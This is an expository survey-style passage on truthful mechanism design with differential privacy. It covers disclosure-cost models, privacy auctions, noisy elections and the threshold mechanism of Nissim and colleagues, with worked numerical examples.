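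For the exponential mechanism, the town draws a short list of agents along with the alternative. The weight of an alternative with total valuation w is proportional to e^(w/a) for some constant a. Expanding this as a power series and multiplying out the powers of w gives a sum of products of individual agents' valuations. The town can therefore draw the alternative by drawing one of these products, and it checks only the agents whose valuations appear in it. If one of them lied, the town discards the false report and draws again. Fotakis and colleagues prove that the lottery is then the same as if the liar had not taken part.

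It remains to show that an honest agent i does at least as well by taking part as by staying away. Let M be the lottery when i takes part and M' the lottery when i stays away. Let v_i be i's expected valuation, and let g be the others' total valuation plus the entropy term. Since M maximises g + v_i, we have g(M) + v_i(M) ≥ g(M') + v_i(M'). Since M' maximises g, we have g(M') ≥ g(M). Adding the two inequalities gives v_i(M) ≥ v_i(M'), so honesty is a dominant strategy.

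The number of checks depends on the number of alternatives and the accuracy required, but not on population size. With ten alternatives and a permitted loss of 0.01 per agent, the town has to check about 230 people on average, whether it has 10,000 residents or 10 million. Fotakis and colleagues also prove that if a truthful mechanism without payments guarantees a fixed share of the largest total valuation, the number of agents it checks must grow at least logarithmically with the number of alternatives.

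The method works best for facts that leave a record. A town can ask for proof of address, and a resident who can't provide it loses only a say in the decision. But the town can't easily check how much somebody would enjoy a swimming pool. Like the payments, the method is also limited because its proof requires each agent's valuation to be part of what the mechanism maximises. Of these constructions, only the imposing lottery applies to revenue and other objectives that aren't sums of valuations.

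## Why some agents will still not report truthfully: the cost of disclosure

The constructions so far count only what an agent gets from the chosen alternative and from its own reaction. But the designer announces the alternative, and the announcement can tell other people something about the reports behind it. If a village of forty people votes to open a clinic for a rare disease, the neighbours will start to guess who has it. An agent who minds such guesses has the utility

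u_i = (utility from the alternative and the reaction) − c_i,

where c_i is the cost of disclosure.

A truthful mechanism can stop being truthful once agents subtract the disclosure cost c_i from their payoffs, because truthfulness only requires an honest report to be at least as good as a false one, and often the two are equally good. In a majority vote, a ballot that doesn't change the winner gains the voter nothing, so a voter who can avoid even a tiny cost by voting falsely will do so. Differential privacy keeps the cost small, but only a mechanism that ignores the reports can bring it to zero. Privacy also reduces each agent's influence on the outcome, and therefore how much the agent gains by reporting honestly.

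### Publishing more than the decision

Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, built an example in which the cost outweighs the reward. A town wants to place one hospital on a street to minimize the residents' total distance from it. The exponential mechanism is not even truthful here. If two residents live at 0 and 2/3, the one at 2/3 does better by claiming to live at 1. All sites on the street then have the same total distance, so the mechanism picks one uniformly at random, and this resident's expected distance is 5/18, about 0.28. An honest report makes the sites beyond 2/3 less likely, which raises the expected distance towards 1/3 as ε grows.

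Xiao therefore starts from the median, which is truthful. The town rounds each reported location to a grid, counts the residents at each grid point, adds a random whole number to each count (plus a constant that keeps the counts from going negative), and builds at the median of the altered counts. Whatever the random numbers are, the altered counts are those of a town with some imaginary extra residents. The median is truthful in any town, so the mechanism is truthful too. The noise makes it differentially private, apart from a tiny allowance for rare events.

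Now suppose the town also publishes the altered counts for other agencies to use. Publishing them doesn't change where the hospital goes, so honesty is still dominant for residents who care only about distance, and the counts satisfy the same privacy guarantee. But residents who also care about disclosure may prefer to lie. Say the grid has only the points 0 and 1, a thousand residents live at 0, and Dana lives at 1. The noise changes each count by k with probability proportional to e^(−0.1|k|). Dana's report can move the hospital only if the noise makes up a difference of about 1,000, which has a probability below 10^(−40). Yet if Dana reports honestly, someone who knows the other addresses and sees the counts can revise the odds on Dana's address by a factor of up to e^0.2, about 1.22. If Dana would report 0 wherever Dana lived, that person would learn nothing about Dana's address from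 the counts, and the hospital would almost certainly go to the same place.

Xiao proves that a resident can do better by misreporting on a grid of about √n points. When n residents live at 0 and n is large, one more resident loses at most e^(−(1−e^(−ε))²n) by reporting falsely, a bound that shrinks exponentially with n. The cost of disclosure from an honest report stays at least proportional to ε. That resident is therefore better off always reporting 0, wherever they live, unless their concern for privacy is also exponentially small.

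The problem comes from the extra publication, since Dana's report always affects the counts but almost never affects the hospital. Xiao finds the same problem with statistical summaries such as census tables. If a summary accurately answers a rich enough set of yes-or-no questions, then close to any list of types there is another list for which somebody loses at least a fixed amount by reporting honestly, even if the summary is differentially private.

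### Four formulas for the cost

How much this example matters depends on c_i. Xiao assumes that a report unrelated to the agent's type costs nothing and that a truthful report costs at least an amount proportional to ε, but others have made different assumptions.

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) sets agent i's privacy cost to c_i = ε · v_i, where v_i is the agent's privacy valuation. An ε-differentially private computation can lower a person's expected future utility by a share of at most about ε, so the natural measure of the cost of taking part is ε times the utility at stake. This cost doesn't depend on what the agent reports, so in a mechanism with a fixed ε it could make people stay away but could not give them a reason to lie about their types.

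Xiao's first version, from January 2011, used mutual information, which measures how much the outcome reduces uncertainty about the type on average. If σ_i is the agent's strategy and t_−i the other agents' types, then

c_i = v_i · I(t_i ; M(t_−i, σ_i(t_i))).

This measure requires a probability distribution over agent i's types. It also gives every bit of information the same weight, although most people would rather reveal the last digit of their salary than the first.

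Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, let the cost depend on the alternative s that the mechanism actually picks. They hold the other agents' reports fixed and compare how likely s would have been after each report that agent i could have sent:

|c_i(s)| ≤ F_i(largest probability of s / smallest probability of s).

F_i can be any function that approaches 0 as the ratio approaches 1. The absolute value is there because an agent may like disclosure, for instance when it is flattering.

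Nissim and colleagues, in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, assume only that c_i ≤ ε · v_i. They argue that ε measures the most any outcome can reveal, and that such an outcome may be extremely rare, so ε · v_i is a good upper bound on the cost but a poor estimate of it. The bound also holds if the cost is v_i times the mutual information, which is at most ε in nats, or if it follows the formula of Chen and colleagues with F_i equal to v_i times the logarithm. A designer who knows only an upper bound can't use the loss of privacy to deter anyone, whereas Ghosh and Roth's proofs need the cost to be at least ε · v_i.

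A game that Nissim and colleagues call "Rye or Wholewheat" shows the difference between these formulas. Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks which bread Bob prefers. Bob is equally likely to prefer either, and doesn't want Alice to know. The mutual information is one bit if Bob answers honestly and zero if Bob tosses a coin, though the coin toss gets Bob the preferred bread only half the time. But Alice hears "rye" half the time in both cases, so Alice cannot tell from the answer which strategy Bob used.

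Because Alice always does as Bob asks, no finite ε describes this game. Suppose instead that Alice follows the request with probability 73% and otherwise uses the other bread, which makes ε equal to 1. With v_i = 1, the costs are:

| Model | Formula | Bob answers honestly | Bob tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Roth | ε · v_i | 1 | 1 |
| Xiao, first version | v_i times mutual information, in bits | 0.16 | 0 |
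| Chen and colleagues, with F_i(x) = v_i · ln x | depends on the sandwich | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Nissim and colleagues | at most ε · v_i | at most 1 | at most 1 |

Xiao's 2012 revision replaced mutual information with a measure that needs no distribution over types, but the new measure still depends on Bob's strategy and gives the coin toss a cost of zero. Xiao argues that the right measure depends on what the observer assumes, and that Alice learns nothing if she knows Bob tosses coins. Chen and colleagues disagree, because an observer's beliefs depend on the strategy she thinks Bob is using, and Bob can't change those beliefs by secretly switching strategies. The coin toss does, however, make Alice's guess wrong half the time. So the dispute is partly about whether Bob minds what Alice believes or minds her being right.

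### The valuation is a secret too

Ghosh and Roth apply their formula to a survey. An analyst wants to know how many of n people have a medical condition. The hospital already holds the records, so people cannot lie about the condition. But the analyst must pay them for the use of their data, and they can lie about their valuations v_i. Offering everyone the same small sum would bias the result, because only people with low valuations would accept.

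If people don't mind revealing their valuations, an auction solves the problem. With 1,000 people, the analyst can buy from the 900 who report the lowest valuations and pay each of them ε times the 901st lowest. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a person's report affects only whether they sell, not the price they get. The analyst counts half of the other 100 as having the condition, which adds an error of at most 50 to the noise that privacy requires. Ghosh and Roth show that an auction of this kind reaches a given accuracy at the lowest cost among mechanisms in which no seller envies another's deal. *Selling Data at an Auction under Privacy Constraints* (2020) criticises it for giving everyone the same ε, which protects some people more than they need.

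But people usually do mind disclosing their valuations, because a valuation reveals something about the data behind it. In Ghosh and Roth's example, somebody visits an oncologist and then asks a much higher price to give up their medical privacy. Pai and Roth add that the valuations reported in an AIDS survey might form a low cluster and a high one, from which the analyst would learn roughly how common the disease is before buying any data.

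Ghosh and Roth prove that a survey which takes this into account is impossible under the following premises:

- The cost to agent i is exactly ε_i · v_i, where ε_i measures how much agent i's information can affect the published result.
- That information includes the valuation as well as the medical condition.
- Valuations have no upper limit.
- The mechanism asks people for their valuations, and honest answers are best.
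- Nobody ends up worse off than by staying away, a condition called individual rationality.
- Payments are finite.

*Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (2014) concludes that no such mechanism can distinguish a population in which everyone has the condition from one in which no one does.

The premises conflict if agent i's information affects the result, which makes ε_i greater than zero. The agent's cost, ε_i · v_i, is the same whatever valuation the agent reports, so the agent will report whichever valuation brings the highest payment. Honesty can be best only if the payment doesn't depend on the reported valuation, and the payment is then at most some fixed sum P. If P is $100 and ε_i is 0.01, everyone with a valuation above $10,000 loses by taking part, which individual rationality forbids. The analyst can avoid this only by setting ε_i to zero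 for every agent, so nobody's information can affect the result. Changing people's conditions one at a time then never changes the distribution of the published estimate, so it is the same whether nobody has the condition or everybody does.

Each way around the result drops one of its premises. If valuations lie in a known range, a high enough payment compensates every agent. Nissim and colleagues accept that a few agents with very high valuations will not be truthful, and design the mechanism for the rest.

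*Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of valuations among people with the condition and among people without it. Pai and Roth describe the construction, in which the analyst offers everyone the same contract. Suppose ε is 0.1, and valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100 for healthy people and between $0 and $500 for ill people. The contract pays $8 if the records show that the person is healthy and $40 if they show that the person is ill. Healthy people accept if their valuation is below $80 and ill people if theirs is below $400, so 80% of each group accept, and the decision reveals nothing about the condition. But if the analyst is wrong about the distributions and ill people's valuations actually run up to $1,000, only 40% of ill people accept, and an ill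 person is three times as likely to refuse as a healthy one.

Ligett and Roth's method, also from 2012, needs no known distribution but gives up individual rationality. In Pai and Roth's account, the surveyor stops people in the street and makes an offer they can refuse but can't avoid. Refusing or walking away also reveals something about them. Suppose selling would cost someone $12 in privacy, refusing would cost $5, and the offer is $10. Accepting leaves this person $2 worse off and refusing $5 worse off, so they accept. Anyone whose cost is covered accepts too, so the only departures from the simple rule of accepting when the offer covers the cost are extra acceptances, which help the surveyor. The method gets accurate results by making some people worse off than if they had never met the surveyor.

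### An election that stays truthful

The survey has to pay people because they don't care about its result. Voters do care who wins, and Chen and colleagues show that this can be enough. Two candidates, A and B, stand for election. The mechanism draws a whole number r, where the probability of r = k is proportional to e^(−ε|k|/2), and elects A if A's votes minus B's votes are at least r. It announces the winner but not the count. (Chen and colleagues print ε in place of ε/2, but a switched vote moves the margin by two, so their version is 2ε-differentially private. The argument works either way.)

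Suppose a voter prefers A and gains u if A wins instead of B. We compare an honest vote with a vote for B, holding everyone else's votes and the number r fixed.

If the winner is the same whether or not the voter reports truthfully, the voter is indifferent. The voter's utility from the election is the same, and so is the cost of disclosure, because c_i depends on the winner, the mechanism and the other votes but not on their own ballot.

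If the voter's report changes the winner, the honest vote elects A and the false one elects B, because a vote for A can only help A. The voter therefore gains u by voting honestly. By differential privacy, the effect of disclosure is at most F_i(e^ε) in either direction whichever candidate wins, so voting falsely can improve it by at most 2F_i(e^ε). Voting honestly is at least as good if u ≥ 2F_i(e^ε).

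The comparison holds for every r, so the voter would vote honestly even after learning r, as long as the public didn't learn it too. The condition doesn't depend on the number of voters. If u = 1 and F_i is v_i times the logarithm, ε = 0.1 is small enough to meet the condition for every voter whose v_i is at most 5. At ε = 0.1, the noise reduces the expected number of voters who get the candidate they prefer by less than four, however many people vote.

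With 600 votes for A and 400 for B, one vote changes the winner with a probability of about 2.3 in a million, so the expected gain from honesty is tiny. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the expected gain from avoiding disclosure is tiny too, because it arises only when the vote changes the winner. If we know only that c_i is at most ε · v_i, we can't rule out that a voter with v_i = 4 gains 0.4 by lying, far more than the expected gain from honesty. That is why Nissim and colleagues need a separate reward, such as the free magazine in their poll or the power to restrict reactions.

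The argument for the case in which the winner stays the same would fail if the officials published the noisy count, as Xiao's town did, because a false vote would then change the published result even when it didn't change the winner. Payments raise the same problem, which Chen and colleagues address in a noisy version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. If valuations are whole dollars up to M, the mechanism publishes the gap between an alternative and the winner only when the gap is at most M, because larger gaps can't affect anyone's payment. A false report then changes the payment information without changing the winner at most about 2M times as often as it changes the winner, so a small enough ε again makes honesty best, though only on average over the noise.

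If everybody knows that the whole precinct favours the same candidate, but not which one, the election result reveals every voter's preference. Chen and colleagues don't count this as a privacy cost, because they measure only what one vote adds once the others are known. A voter who doesn't care who wins has u = 0, so the condition fails for any positive F_i(e^ε).

### What agents fear, and whether asking directly is enough

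Chen and colleagues assume that a small change in other people's beliefs does little harm, but they note that this may not hold when an employer ranks job applicants. Slightly more doubt about an applicant may move that person down one place, which can be enough to lose the job. Chen and colleagues respond that applicants rarely know where the cut-off is, so in advance the harm looks like a small change in the chance of rejection.

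*Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) measures the privacy loss from a data release by how it affects a receiver's decisions, instead of their beliefs alone. A custodian holds the data and publishes a result computed from it. The receiver updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes whichever action is worst for privacy, such as naming a $5,000 range that they think contains someone's salary. The loss is the difference between how well the receiver does with and without the published result. A release counts as private if this loss stays below a chosen limit with high probability. Ordinary differential privacy is a special case, but the definition also covers releases without randomness, such as exact census totals. In this framework the custodian already has the true data, so it does not settle whether people would have reported truthfully.

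Economists have also derived the cost of disclosure from its later consequences, usually in models of repeated purchases. Pai and Roth review several. In Taylor's 2004 model, a shop can sell its customer records to another shop. Customers who foresee this buy less, so the first shop may prefer to promise not to sell the records. In a model by Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, customers can hide their past purchases from a seller who would otherwise charge them more. If hiding is free, all customers do it and end up worse off. In such models v_i results from how people trade and can be negative, whereas the four formulas take it as given.

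The cost of disclosure also puts the revelation principle in doubt. A direct mechanism gives the same outcomes as the one it replaces, but it can require agents to reveal more. Somebody who accepts an offer of $40 tells the surveyor only that their cost is below about $40. In the direct version they would have to state the exact figure, which is worse for them if they want to keep it from the surveyor.

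Chen et al. and Nissim et al. avoid this by assuming that a trusted party or cryptography hides everything except the announced outcome. Even then, agents have preferences about the mechanism as well as its outcome. Replacing a mechanism with its direct version can't raise ε, because the direct version uses only actions that some type would have taken. The harm from disclosure therefore stays bounded, but the actual harm may differ between the two mechanisms, and honesty may be best in one but not the other. In 2013, Pai and Roth listed as an open question whether the revelation principle holds for such agents, and suggested that designers might achieve more with Nash equilibria than with dominant strategies.

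## Truthful for most agents, arbitrary for the rest

When privacy valuations have no upper limit, no mechanism can compensate every agent for disclosure, as Ghosh and Roth proved for surveys. In *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, Nissim and colleagues therefore compensate only the agents whose valuation v_i is below a threshold. These agents strictly prefer to report truthfully, and the others may report anything. The design is useful only if a few false reports do little damage.

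### How much k false reports can cost

Suppose at most k agents report falsely, and the designer picks the alternative s' with the highest f(t', s). Let s* be the best alternative for the true types, so that f(t, s*) = opt(t). Picking s' instead of s* loses at most 2kΔ, where Δ is the sensitivity of f. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix any alternative s and change the reports back to the true types, one agent at a time. Each change moves f by at most Δ, and at most k agents need changing, so f(t', s) and f(t, s) differ by at most kΔ.
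2. Apply this to s*. Judged by the reports, s* is still worth at least opt(t) − kΔ. Since s' is the best alternative for the reports, f(t', s') is at least opt(t) − kΔ too.
3. Apply it to s'. Its true value is at most kΔ below its reported value, so f(t, s') ≥ opt(t) − 2kΔ.

If the designer's choice falls short of the best reported value by x, the same steps give a total loss of at most 2kΔ + x.

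The factor of 2 arises because false reports can make the best alternative look worse and another look better, as in the magazine poll. When a false report affects only one alternative, as with the seller's two prices, the loss is at most kΔ.

Other rules can at most halve the bound. Suppose 10,000 readers' reports split evenly between magazines A and B, and 100 of the reports are false. The true count may be 5,100 to 4,900 in favour of A, or the reverse. If a rule picks A with probability p on these reports, its expected loss is 200(1 − p) votes in the first case and 200p in the second, so it is at least 100 in one of them.

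### A poll that rewards honest readers

In the poll, the publisher sends each reader the magazine they name as their favourite. Nissim and colleagues use the exponential mechanism to pick the winner, with each magazine's number of votes as its value, so Δ = 1. The publisher announces the winner and uses cryptography to hide everything else, so that even the publisher doesn't know which magazine each reader received.

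Let g be the least a reader can lose by receiving a magazine other than their favourite. A reader who answers falsely is certain to lose at least g, and can reduce their loss from disclosure by at most ε · v_i, because the disclosure loss from an honest answer is no more than that. Honesty is therefore strictly best for every reader with v_i below g/ε, whatever the other readers do.

The exponential mechanism gives a magazine that trails the leader by x reported votes e^(−εx/2) times the leader's weight. With m magazines, the poll picks one that trails by x or more with probability at most (m − 1) · e^(−εx/2). If k readers are non-participating, their answers can make the true gap up to 2k votes larger than the reported one.

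Suppose there are two magazines and 10,000 readers, with g = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. Readers with valuations below 50 answer honestly, but 100 readers have higher valuations and may not. With x = 1,000, the chance of error is at most e^(−5), or about 0.7%. So with at least about 99.3% probability, the winner is within 1,200 votes of the most popular magazine. This margin allows 1,000 votes for randomness and 200 for false answers.

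The publisher has to balance the two sources of error, because a larger ε sharpens the poll but lowers the threshold. Suppose that the share of readers with a valuation above v is 0.5/v, which fits the 100 readers above 50. The guarantees at 99.3% are then:

| ε | Threshold g/ε | Readers above it | Votes lost to randomness | Votes lost to false answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
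| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 200 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 500 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

The free copy works as a reward only if readers care which magazine they get. A reader who likes both almost equally has less than g to lose and may answer falsely even with a low privacy valuation. Nissim and colleagues suggest that the publisher may not mind such errors. That is reasonable if the aim is to please readers, but if it is to count favourites, these readers also belong among the non-participating ones, and 100 may be far too few.

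### The general mechanism

Most decisions don't come with a free magazine. Nissim and colleagues then use the lottery between the exponential mechanism and the commitment mechanism, with a penalty large enough to outweigh the cost of disclosure as well. Write δ for the probability of the commitment mechanism and g for the gap (q and γ in the original lottery). The mechanism works as follows:

1. The designer announces a threshold v_max and a default report, which can be any type.
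2. Agents whose valuation is at most v_max report their types. The designer asks all others to send the default report.
3. The designer runs the lottery on the reports, with a uniform draw in the commitment mechanism. Whichever part picks the alternative, the designer holds each agent to the reaction that fits the report and announces only the alternative.

Agents don't have to state a privacy valuation. Some agents who send the default report do have the type it names, so sending it doesn't prove that an agent has a high valuation.

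Honest reporting is strictly best for every agent with v_i ≤ v_max if

(v_max + 4) · ε ≤ δg/|S|.

The proof follows that of the original lottery, with two changes. Utility from the alternative and the reaction now lies between −1 and 1, twice the previous range, so a lie gains less than 4ε through the exponential mechanism, for ε up to 1. Holding the agent to the wrong reaction can only reduce that gain. A lie can also reduce the agent's loss from disclosure, by at most v_i · ε, which is no more than v_max · ε. The total gain is therefore below (v_max + 4)ε, while the expected penalty is at least δg/|S|. None of these steps depends on what the other agents report.

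The proof assumes that disclosure never benefits an agent. If some agents do benefit from disclosure, a lie can change its value by as much as 2v_i · ε, and the designer must replace v_max with 2v_max in the condition. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* makes this allowance in its mechanism.

Privacy concerns make the condition much harder to meet. With ten alternatives and a gap of 0.1, the original lottery needed ε to be at most q/200. If the designer also wants agents with valuations up to 100 to report honestly, ε must be at most δ/10,400.

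### How much the objective loses

Nissim and colleagues let the threshold grow with the population and set v_max = n^α for some α between 0 and 1. They assume that at most n^α agents have valuations above it, and that f lies between 0 and nΔ. The expected loss then has three main parts:

- The commitment mechanism runs with probability δ and loses at most nΔ, which adds δnΔ.
- At most n^α agents report falsely, which adds 2n^αΔ by the general bound.
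- The exponential mechanism comes within 2Δ ln(n|S|)/ε of the best reported value with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n.

In the remaining cases the exponential mechanism loses at most nΔ, which adds another Δ on average. (The printed proof skips the step from reported values back to true ones. Including that step changes the stated bound only by this last Δ.)

The designer still has to choose δ and ε. If n^α is at least 4, then v_max + 4 is at most 2n^α, so honesty is strictly best with

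δ = 2n^α · ε|S|/g.

Substituting this into δnΔ gives a loss of 2n^(1+α) · ε|S|Δ/g, which rises with ε, while the exponential mechanism's loss falls with it. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

ε = n^(−(1+α)/2) · sqrt(g ln(n|S|)/|S|).

Each of them is then 2Δ · n^((1+α)/2) · sqrt(|S| ln(n|S|)/g). Since α is at most 1, n^α never exceeds n^((1+α)/2), so false reports don't add anything of a higher order. The total loss is of order

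Δ · n^((1+α)/2) · sqrt(|S| ln(n|S|)/g).

The requirement that n^α be at least 4 is easy to meet when α is 1/4, since 256 agents are enough. When α is 0.1, it takes about a million agents. A designer with a smaller population can keep v_max + 4 in the formula, which gives a slightly worse bound.

Without privacy concerns the loss was of order n^(1/2), so protecting against them multiplies it by about n^(α/2). With ten alternatives, a gap of 0.1, Δ = 1, α = 1/4 and a million agents, the threshold is 32 and the commitment mechanism runs 45% of the time. The bound on the loss is 0.90 per agent, compared with 0.20 for the original lottery. For 100 million agents, the threshold is 100, the commitment mechanism runs 9% of the time, and the bound is 0.18, compared with 0.024 for the original lottery.

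### How many agents are above the threshold

Nissim and colleagues call a population (α, β)-admissible if the share of agents with valuations above n^α is at most n^(−β). The mechanism needs β = 1 − α, so at most n^α agents can have valuations above the threshold. Whether a population qualifies depends on how quickly the share of agents with valuations above v falls as v grows.

A finite average already limits the tail. If the average valuation is 2, at most 2% of agents can have a valuation above 100, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 2. In general, if the average is C, the share above v is at most C/v. The same argument applied to v^p shows that if the average of v^p is finite, the share above v is at most a constant divided by v^p. At the threshold n^α, that share is of order n^(−pα). It is small enough when pα ≥ 1 − α, or

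α ≥ 1/(p + 1).

A finite average (p = 1) therefore gives α = 1/2, and a finite variance (p = 2) gives α = 1/3. If the average of v^p is finite for every p, α can be as close to 0 as the designer likes. For a normal distribution, the threshold only has to grow like a power of ln n. Pai and Roth stress in their survey that honest reporting can be dominant for almost all agents even when valuations have no upper limit.

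Admissibility asks for more than the designer needs. With 100 million agents and α = 1/4, it allows only 100 of them to have a valuation above 100. Their false reports cost at most 200 units, or 0.000002 per agent, while the rest of the bound is 0.18. The designer could accept 100,000 non-participating agents, who would add just 0.002 per agent. It is therefore better to lower the threshold. If k agents are above v_max, the derivation goes through as before and gives a loss of at most

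4Δ · sqrt(n · v_max · |S| ln(n|S|)/g) + 2kΔ + Δ.

Balancing the first two terms gives a threshold of n^(1/(2p+1)) instead of n^(1/(p+1)). Apart from constants and logarithms, the results are:

| Share of agents above v | Threshold in the paper | Loss per agent | Lower threshold | Loss per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√v | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/6) | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/4) |
| 1/v | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(1/3) | n^(−1/3) |
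| 1/v² | n^(1/3) | n^(−1/3) | n^(1/5) | n^(−2/5) |
| 1/v⁴ | n^(1/5) | n^(−2/5) | n^(1/9) | n^(−4/9) |

Heavy tails slow the fall in loss per agent, but the loss still goes to zero even in the top row, where the average valuation is infinite. Halving it there takes 64 times as many agents with the paper's threshold and 16 times as many with the lower threshold.

The guarantee breaks if a fixed share of agents can't be compensated. For example, when 7% of agents have infinite valuations, they are non-participating at every threshold, and the bound on the damage they can cause stays at 0.14Δ per agent however large the population is.

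### Selling a digital good

Nissim and colleagues apply the mechanism to a seller of a digital good. Buyers' values are multiples of 1/q from 0 to 1, and the possible prices are the same multiples, excluding 0. As before, the seller holds each buyer to the purchase decision that fits the reported value. Buyers can pay and receive the good privately, so only the price reveals anything about them.

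A buyer who gets the good receives, besides the surplus, a small bonus of 1/(2q), which represents a preference for having the good. This bonus creates the gap. Let q be 10 and consider a buyer with value 0.7 who reports 0.6. This changes the outcome only at a price of 0.7, where an honest buyer has a surplus of exactly 0. Without the bonus, the buyer would lose nothing by missing the purchase, but with it they lose 0.05. If the buyer reports 0.8 instead and the price is 0.8, they pay 0.1 more than the good is worth to them and get the bonus of 0.05, for a net loss of 0.05. The gap is therefore 1/(2q).

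There are q prices, so |S|/g is 2q² and the revenue loss is of order n^((1+α)/2) · q · sqrt(ln(nq)). The seller can lose at most 1 per buyer, and with ten prices and α = 1/4, the full bound drops below that only at about two million buyers.

For the earlier example with prices of 0.5 and 1 and values of 0.7 and 1.2, a direct calculation gives a much better guarantee than the general bound. Suppose there are 100,000 buyers and the seller wants honest reports from everyone with a privacy valuation up to 10. One report changes the odds between the two prices by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so a lie reduces a buyer's disclosure cost by at most 10 · ε/2 = 5ε. A high-value buyer who lies also gains at most ε/16 by making the low price more likely. Under the commitment mechanism, the lie costs that buyer 0.1 on average, so honesty is strictly best if δ is at least 51ε. With ε = 0.00066 and δ = 0.034,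 the expected revenue loss is below 1,700, or 0.017 per buyer, compared with about 0.37 per buyer under the general bound with the same threshold.

Each buyer with a higher valuation adds at most one unit to the loss, because a false report affects revenue at only one of the two prices. A thousand such buyers would raise the bound on the loss from 0.017 to 0.027 per buyer. If 20,000 buyers had valuations above 10, the bound would be 0.217, close to the 0.25 that the seller could guarantee by ignoring the reports and tossing a coin.

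### The designer has to know the tail

The designer has to fix the threshold before any reports come in, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the designer guesses the number of agents above it. *Redrawing the Boundaries* studies a related problem, a survey that buys access to medical records, and shows why setting the threshold from agents' reported valuations fails there.

The paper assumes a weaker worry about disclosure. People who have the condition care about being told apart from healthy people with the same or a lower valuation, but they don't mind revealing their valuation except where it hints at the condition. The analyst sets a budget B for n people and pays B/n to everyone whose valuation v_i satisfies 2εv_i ≤ B/n. The analyst counts everyone else as healthy, whatever the records show, and publishes the total with some noise. With a budget of $10,000 for 10,000 people, each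 payment is $1, which at ε = 0.1 covers valuations up to $5.

Nobody in this survey ends up worse off by taking part. An ill person with a high valuation gets no money, but the published count is exactly what it would be if that person were healthy. False entries can only lower the count, by up to 300 if 300 ill people have valuations above $5. The noise adds an error of less than 53 with 99% probability.

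The analyst cannot guarantee accuracy by raising the budget whenever valuations turn out to be high. The paper proves this even under the weaker worry, with an argument much like Ghosh and Roth's. Suppose that people fall ill one at a time, each with a valuation too high for the payment to cover any noticeable disclosure. The published count then has to stay almost the same throughout, even though everyone is ill at the end. So no voluntary survey with finite payments and honest reports can be accurate for all valuations, and the analyst has to know something about the valuations beforehand.

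Other researchers assume that the designer knows the distribution of valuations but not each player's valuation. *Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) studies an analyst who wants to estimate how a response, such as an answer about habits, depends on other features. The analyst can verify the features, so players can lie only about the response. The analyst randomly splits the players into two groups, fits a noisy model to each group, and pays each player according to how well their report agrees with the other group's model. Players with privacy costs below a threshold report truthfully, and the analysis allows the others to report anything.

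In that design, false reports also weaken honest players' incentives, because they distort the model that determines everyone's pay. Truthful reporting is therefore only an approximate Bayesian equilibrium. In Nissim and colleagues' mechanism, false reports don't give a participating agent a reason to lie, though they can mislead the designer.

Cummings and colleagues assume that the share of players with costs above τ is at most τ^(−p) for some p above 1. This bound must hold separately for every combination of features and response. Ill people may have higher costs than healthy ones, for example, but their costs must also satisfy the bound. With p = 2, the share of players the guarantee doesn't cover can shrink almost as fast as n^(−1/3).

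The threshold reappears in later work. *Truthful Generalized Linear Models* (2022) makes truthful reporting an approximate equilibrium for all but about n^δ of the n agents, where δ is a small constant. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* (2024) defines its threshold so that, with probability 1 − β, at least a share 1 − α of agents fall below it. The analyst must know the distribution of privacy costs to calculate this threshold.

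Evidence on real valuations gives reason to worry about the tail. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 American Facebook users what they would charge to share five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers. A computer drew a price between $0 and $95, and users selected for the exchange sold their data if the price was at least what they had asked for. Users refused to share at any price 18.3% of the time, ranging from 7% for their answers in the survey itself to 31.7% for their lists of friends and followers. Only 3.7% of users refused for all five kinds.

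The figures don't measure v_i directly, because the users were selling the data itself. Someone who would never do that might still accept a mechanism that reveals almost nothing about them. Also, no offer went above $95, so answering "at any price" instead of, say, $200 made no difference to what a user was paid. In earlier work, Lin found a similar pattern for demographic facts. People valued keeping one private, apart from any practical consequences, at an average of between $0.14 and $2.37, but the valuations had a long right tail.

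How the question is asked also affects the tail. Lin and Strulov-Shlain showed some users a list of prices from $0 to $50 and others a list from $50 to $100. The lower list reduced average valuations by 37–53%, yet it raised the share of users who refused at any price from 15.5% to 21.2%. A designer who uses a pilot survey to choose the threshold may get a different threshold from each version of the questionnaire.

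### What happens to the agents above the threshold

The bound of 2kΔ depends only on how many agents report falsely, so the designer doesn't need to identify them. This suits a mechanism for people who value secrecy, but it also means that nobody can check the designer's guess at k afterwards. Any list of reports could contain no false reports or thousands of them. Counting the default reports doesn't give the number of false ones, since some agents really have the default type and some non-participating agents may send another report.

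The theorem holds for any default report, but a designer should choose it with care. If the seller of the digital good makes a value of 0 the default, every buyer who reports it as requested lowers the apparent revenue at the higher prices, and the errors add up. These buyers also go without the good at every price. In the poll, Nissim and colleagues have the publisher ignore readers who report a high valuation. Ignoring a reader removes one vote from a favourite and adds none to its rival, so 100 such readers can hide a lead of at most 100 votes. The guarantee still has to allow for 200, because these readers may not report their valuations honestly.

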